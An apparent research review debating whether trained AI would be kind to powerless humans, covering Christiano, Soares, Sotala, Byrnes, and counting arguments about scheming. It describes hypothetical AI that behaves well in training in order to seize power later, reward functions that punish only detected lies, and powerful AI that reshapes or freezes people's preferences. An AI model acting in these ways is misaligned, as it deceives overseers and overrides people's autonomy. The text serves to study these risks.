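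Yudkowsky lists about ten contingent causes of human kindness, including our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict others, and concludes that another process would be very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano replies that each cause seems to add some kindness, so a longer list makes kindness look less exceptional. Suppose there are ten possible causes and each is present in half of all minds, independently of the others. If kindness needs all ten, one mind in 1,024 is kind, but if any one of them produces a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 are at least a little kind. Human history alone is not enough to tell which model is closer to the truth.

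Christiano also argues that selection barely acts against tiny amounts of kindness. The policy-gradient formula supports this, because the push against helping is proportional to the reward lost by helping. Kindness that loses a thousandth as much reward fades a thousand times more slowly, and could still be there when training ends. The objection he finds most compelling is that evolution shaped people before they were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. He accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it were trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability. Piche and colleagues saw something similar when selfish training made cooperative language models greedy, although their models faced partners who could respond.

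Soares doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He expects humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship instead of simply granting its wishes. A mind that cares slightly about weak beings may likewise prefer to use its resources to change them into something it likes better. Someone's preferences can also be satisfied in many ways, and an AI that granted wishes literally could leave all but the most careful people worse off.

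Even a well-aimed preference for helping weaker beings may not lead an agent to give them anything. An agent with one unit of resources might keep 1 − x and give them x, with their welfare having a small weight w in its goals. If every unit is worth the same, it maximises (1 − x) + wx and gives nothing for any w below 1. If each extra unit is worth less than the last, it might maximise log(1 − x) + w log x and give a share of w/(1 + w), about a millionth when w is a millionth. Christiano's argument therefore works only if the agent's other wants have diminishing returns, or if help does a great deal of good for the resources it uses.

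### From understanding others to caring about them

Soares's third premise is about empathy. He thinks people probably model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can easily make them feel pain too. An AI with a different architecture might represent humans in a different format from the one it uses for itself, and never develop this link.

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, thinks the link is simpler and more natural than that. Any social being has to simulate others to coordinate with them. Two people carrying a table, for example, usually know without speaking who should take which end. On this account, kindness adds one component to the simulation, a reward when the simulated person gets what they want. The complicated, contingent part of human psychology determines when fear, envy or hatred overrides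 the kindness. An AI that follows instructions well already simulates what people want, so it would have most of what kindness requires.

Multi-agent experiments can test both halves of this proposal. LOLA learners use an exact model of their partner's payoffs to predict how the partner will learn, but this doesn't make them care about the partner, and stronger shapers use similar abilities to extort. Understanding a partner is therefore not enough, but the missing term can be very short. Morri and colleagues' agents estimated their partner's value by swapping roles, then added that estimate to their own value. Mohamed and colleagues' agents predicted others' rewards with a model of their own rewards. Both methods made agents more cooperative, but only because a designer had added the extra term.

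These methods also assume that the other agent resembles the first, which is the weakness Soares would expect. Sotala replies that shared architecture can't be essential, since language models simulate people reasonably well despite being built very differently, and some autistic people learn through explicit reasoning to understand others better than people who rely on intuition do. In the discussion of *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, he suggests that small changes to the reward function might turn an agent that pursues its own well-being into one that also pursues other people's, but he doesn't know which changes. He also warns that such an AI might care only about one person or group, as a young child attaches to its carers.

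### What power and reflection change

One reader objected that Sotala's target shrinks as an agent becomes more powerful. Consider an AI that tries to satisfy whatever preferences people currently have, and another that tries to keep satisfying the preferences people have today, forever. While they are weak, both look kind, because the practical way to satisfy people is to help them. With enough power, the first could change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, and the second could prevent people from ever changing their minds.

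Sotala answered that real kindness would respect people's wish to develop their own preferences. He thinks a very kind and wise person who became superintelligent might stay kind, provided the change also removed any evolved urge to exploit power. He does not expect training to produce this automatically. He describes the right target but doesn't explain how training with weak agents could distinguish it from the other two.

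Soares's last premise is that reflection could destroy whatever kindness an AI has acquired. Suppose an AI is kind to people it can see but indifferent to distant ones. On noticing the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to everyone or abandon it. Similarly, a person who enjoys mocking opponents but has a slight doubt about it may reflect and stop, even though the enjoyment was the stronger feeling. Small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts could therefore have large effects.

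The reviewer of shard theory replied that an agent that already values altruism, and endorses valuing it, will try to avoid changes that it expects to remove that value. This protects kindness only once the agent endorses it, and the reviewer concedes that getting an agent to that point is probably difficult. The multi-agent experiments do not test this premise, because their agents update their policies but do not examine their own goals and decide which to keep.

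### The drives behind human kindness

Steven Byrnes expects algorithms built to maximise an objective to be ruthless by default, and he is also trying to work out why people often aren't. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he points out that a penalty for lying amounts to a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can respond only to lies that it detects. A reward for helping the powerless has the same flaw if it depends on someone seeing the help.

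Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as almost all the rewards in the multi-agent experiments do. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that human social drives are different because they respond to what a person is thinking. In Byrnes's example, if only the sight of a big spider were unpleasant, a person could end the feeling by closing their eyes, so the brain also produces the unpleasant signal when the person merely believes that a spider is near. Similarly, believing that a distant friend is suffering can hurt.

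*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes that a single brain circuit produces four kinds of social reward.

| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to admire me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

This gives people an unreliable reason to help those who cannot repay them. Byrnes expects sympathy to fail when a person isn't paying attention, wrongly thinks the sufferer is doing well, or sees the sufferer as an enemy or as something other than a person. Sympathy also weakens when the sufferer seems unimportant, because the brain scales it by how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. It is therefore likely to be weakest towards those with the least power. Because another's suffering is unpleasant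 to think about, people can also relieve their own discomfort by ignoring the suffering.

Byrnes thinks approval is part of the reason people don't always look away. They enjoy imagining how admirable they would seem to their friends, even when no friend is there. In his most extreme example, an all-powerful being offers him a cup of bubble tea for his spouse if he destroys a planet of happy aliens, and promises that nobody will ever know. He would refuse because his own thoughts about the act would be unpleasant. This resembles the donation game, except that the bystanders are imaginary and always present.

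Readers have challenged parts of this account. One reply to *Social drives 1* cites a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not. This result is hard to explain if seeing someone as an enemy turns sympathy into pleasure at their pain, though people may not do what they say they would. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, another reader argued that approval can keep people enforcing a norm but can't explain why anyone began to enforce it. Byrnes answered that norms could start for other reasons and then sustain themselves.

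An AI developer could search for a reward function that supports kindness, much as evolution did. Byrnes (2026), in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, thinks a full search would take too much compute for large systems, because every candidate reward requires another training run. He thinks designers would have to write most of the reward themselves and then tune a few numbers in a test environment. The tuned reward would also have to produce kindness towards people in a world with superhuman AI, which would be very different from the test environment. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* reports a small search of this kind that found cooperative rewards when selection depended on the group's total payoff. But every member of those groups was a player who could act, so selection did not favour rewards that protect anyone else.

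Byrnes expects the increasing use of reinforcement learning to dilute the niceness that language models acquire by imitating people. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* questioned this, arguing that a perfect imitation of people would include both their ability to invent new things and their social instincts. Byrnes replied that language models imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the process of learning, so further progress would need some other objective to guide it. They disagree about how far imitation can go, and experiments with randomly initialised agents cannot settle that question.

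### Does it matter how many policies are unkind?

Some pessimists argue that many more possible goals ignore human welfare than include it, so a trained AI will probably have one that ignores it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of this counting argument about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A schemer needs its overseers' approval only while they have power over it, so this is the no-leverage problem with people as the weaker party. In the strict version of the argument, more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight.

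Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction. They describe a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost all the functions that fit those examples get most of the other problems wrong. Counting therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but it generalised. Other researchers showed that the bad solutions exist by deliberately training networks that fit their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids these solutions because it does not pick at random among the functions that fit.

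This defeats the strict argument, but it doesn't show that training will find kind policies. One critic pointed out that researchers learned to prevent overfitting by running into it repeatedly, and they may not have as many chances with a scheming AI. Test problems also resemble the training problems, whereas an AI that has only dealt with people who could correct it would face something new if those people lost that ability.

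Counts also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how often a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is a third if one picks two random endpoints, a half if one picks a random point along a radius, and a quarter if one picks a random midpoint inside the circle. A commenter replied that friendly minds would be a tiny share of possible minds under almost any measure that doesn't build friendliness in. The author answered that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce no legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker when the count is further from how developers train AI.

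The repeated donation game gives a more direct test of counts, because they can be compared with what agents learn. In LaPorte and colleagues' study, stable cooperators far outnumbered stable defectors, but learning ended in full cooperation only somewhat more often than in full defection. When the partner cannot act, the count can be irrelevant. An agent trained with such partners learns not to help if it is rewarded only for its own payoff, and learns to help if its reward gives their payoff a weight above c/b, regardless of how many possible policies would help.

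A count of policies could matter if training never includes a partner without power. The rewards then don't determine how the agent will treat one, so its behavior depends on its starting policy, its architecture and which familiar situation the new one resembles. An agent might treat a silent partner as a defector, or help it as it helps everyone else. For language models, a count that weights all policies equally is an especially poor guide, because human text contains many examples of people caring for infants and animals. Baker's test, which pairs a trained agent with fixed partners, could directly measure how the agent treats a powerless partner if one of the fixed partners had no actions.
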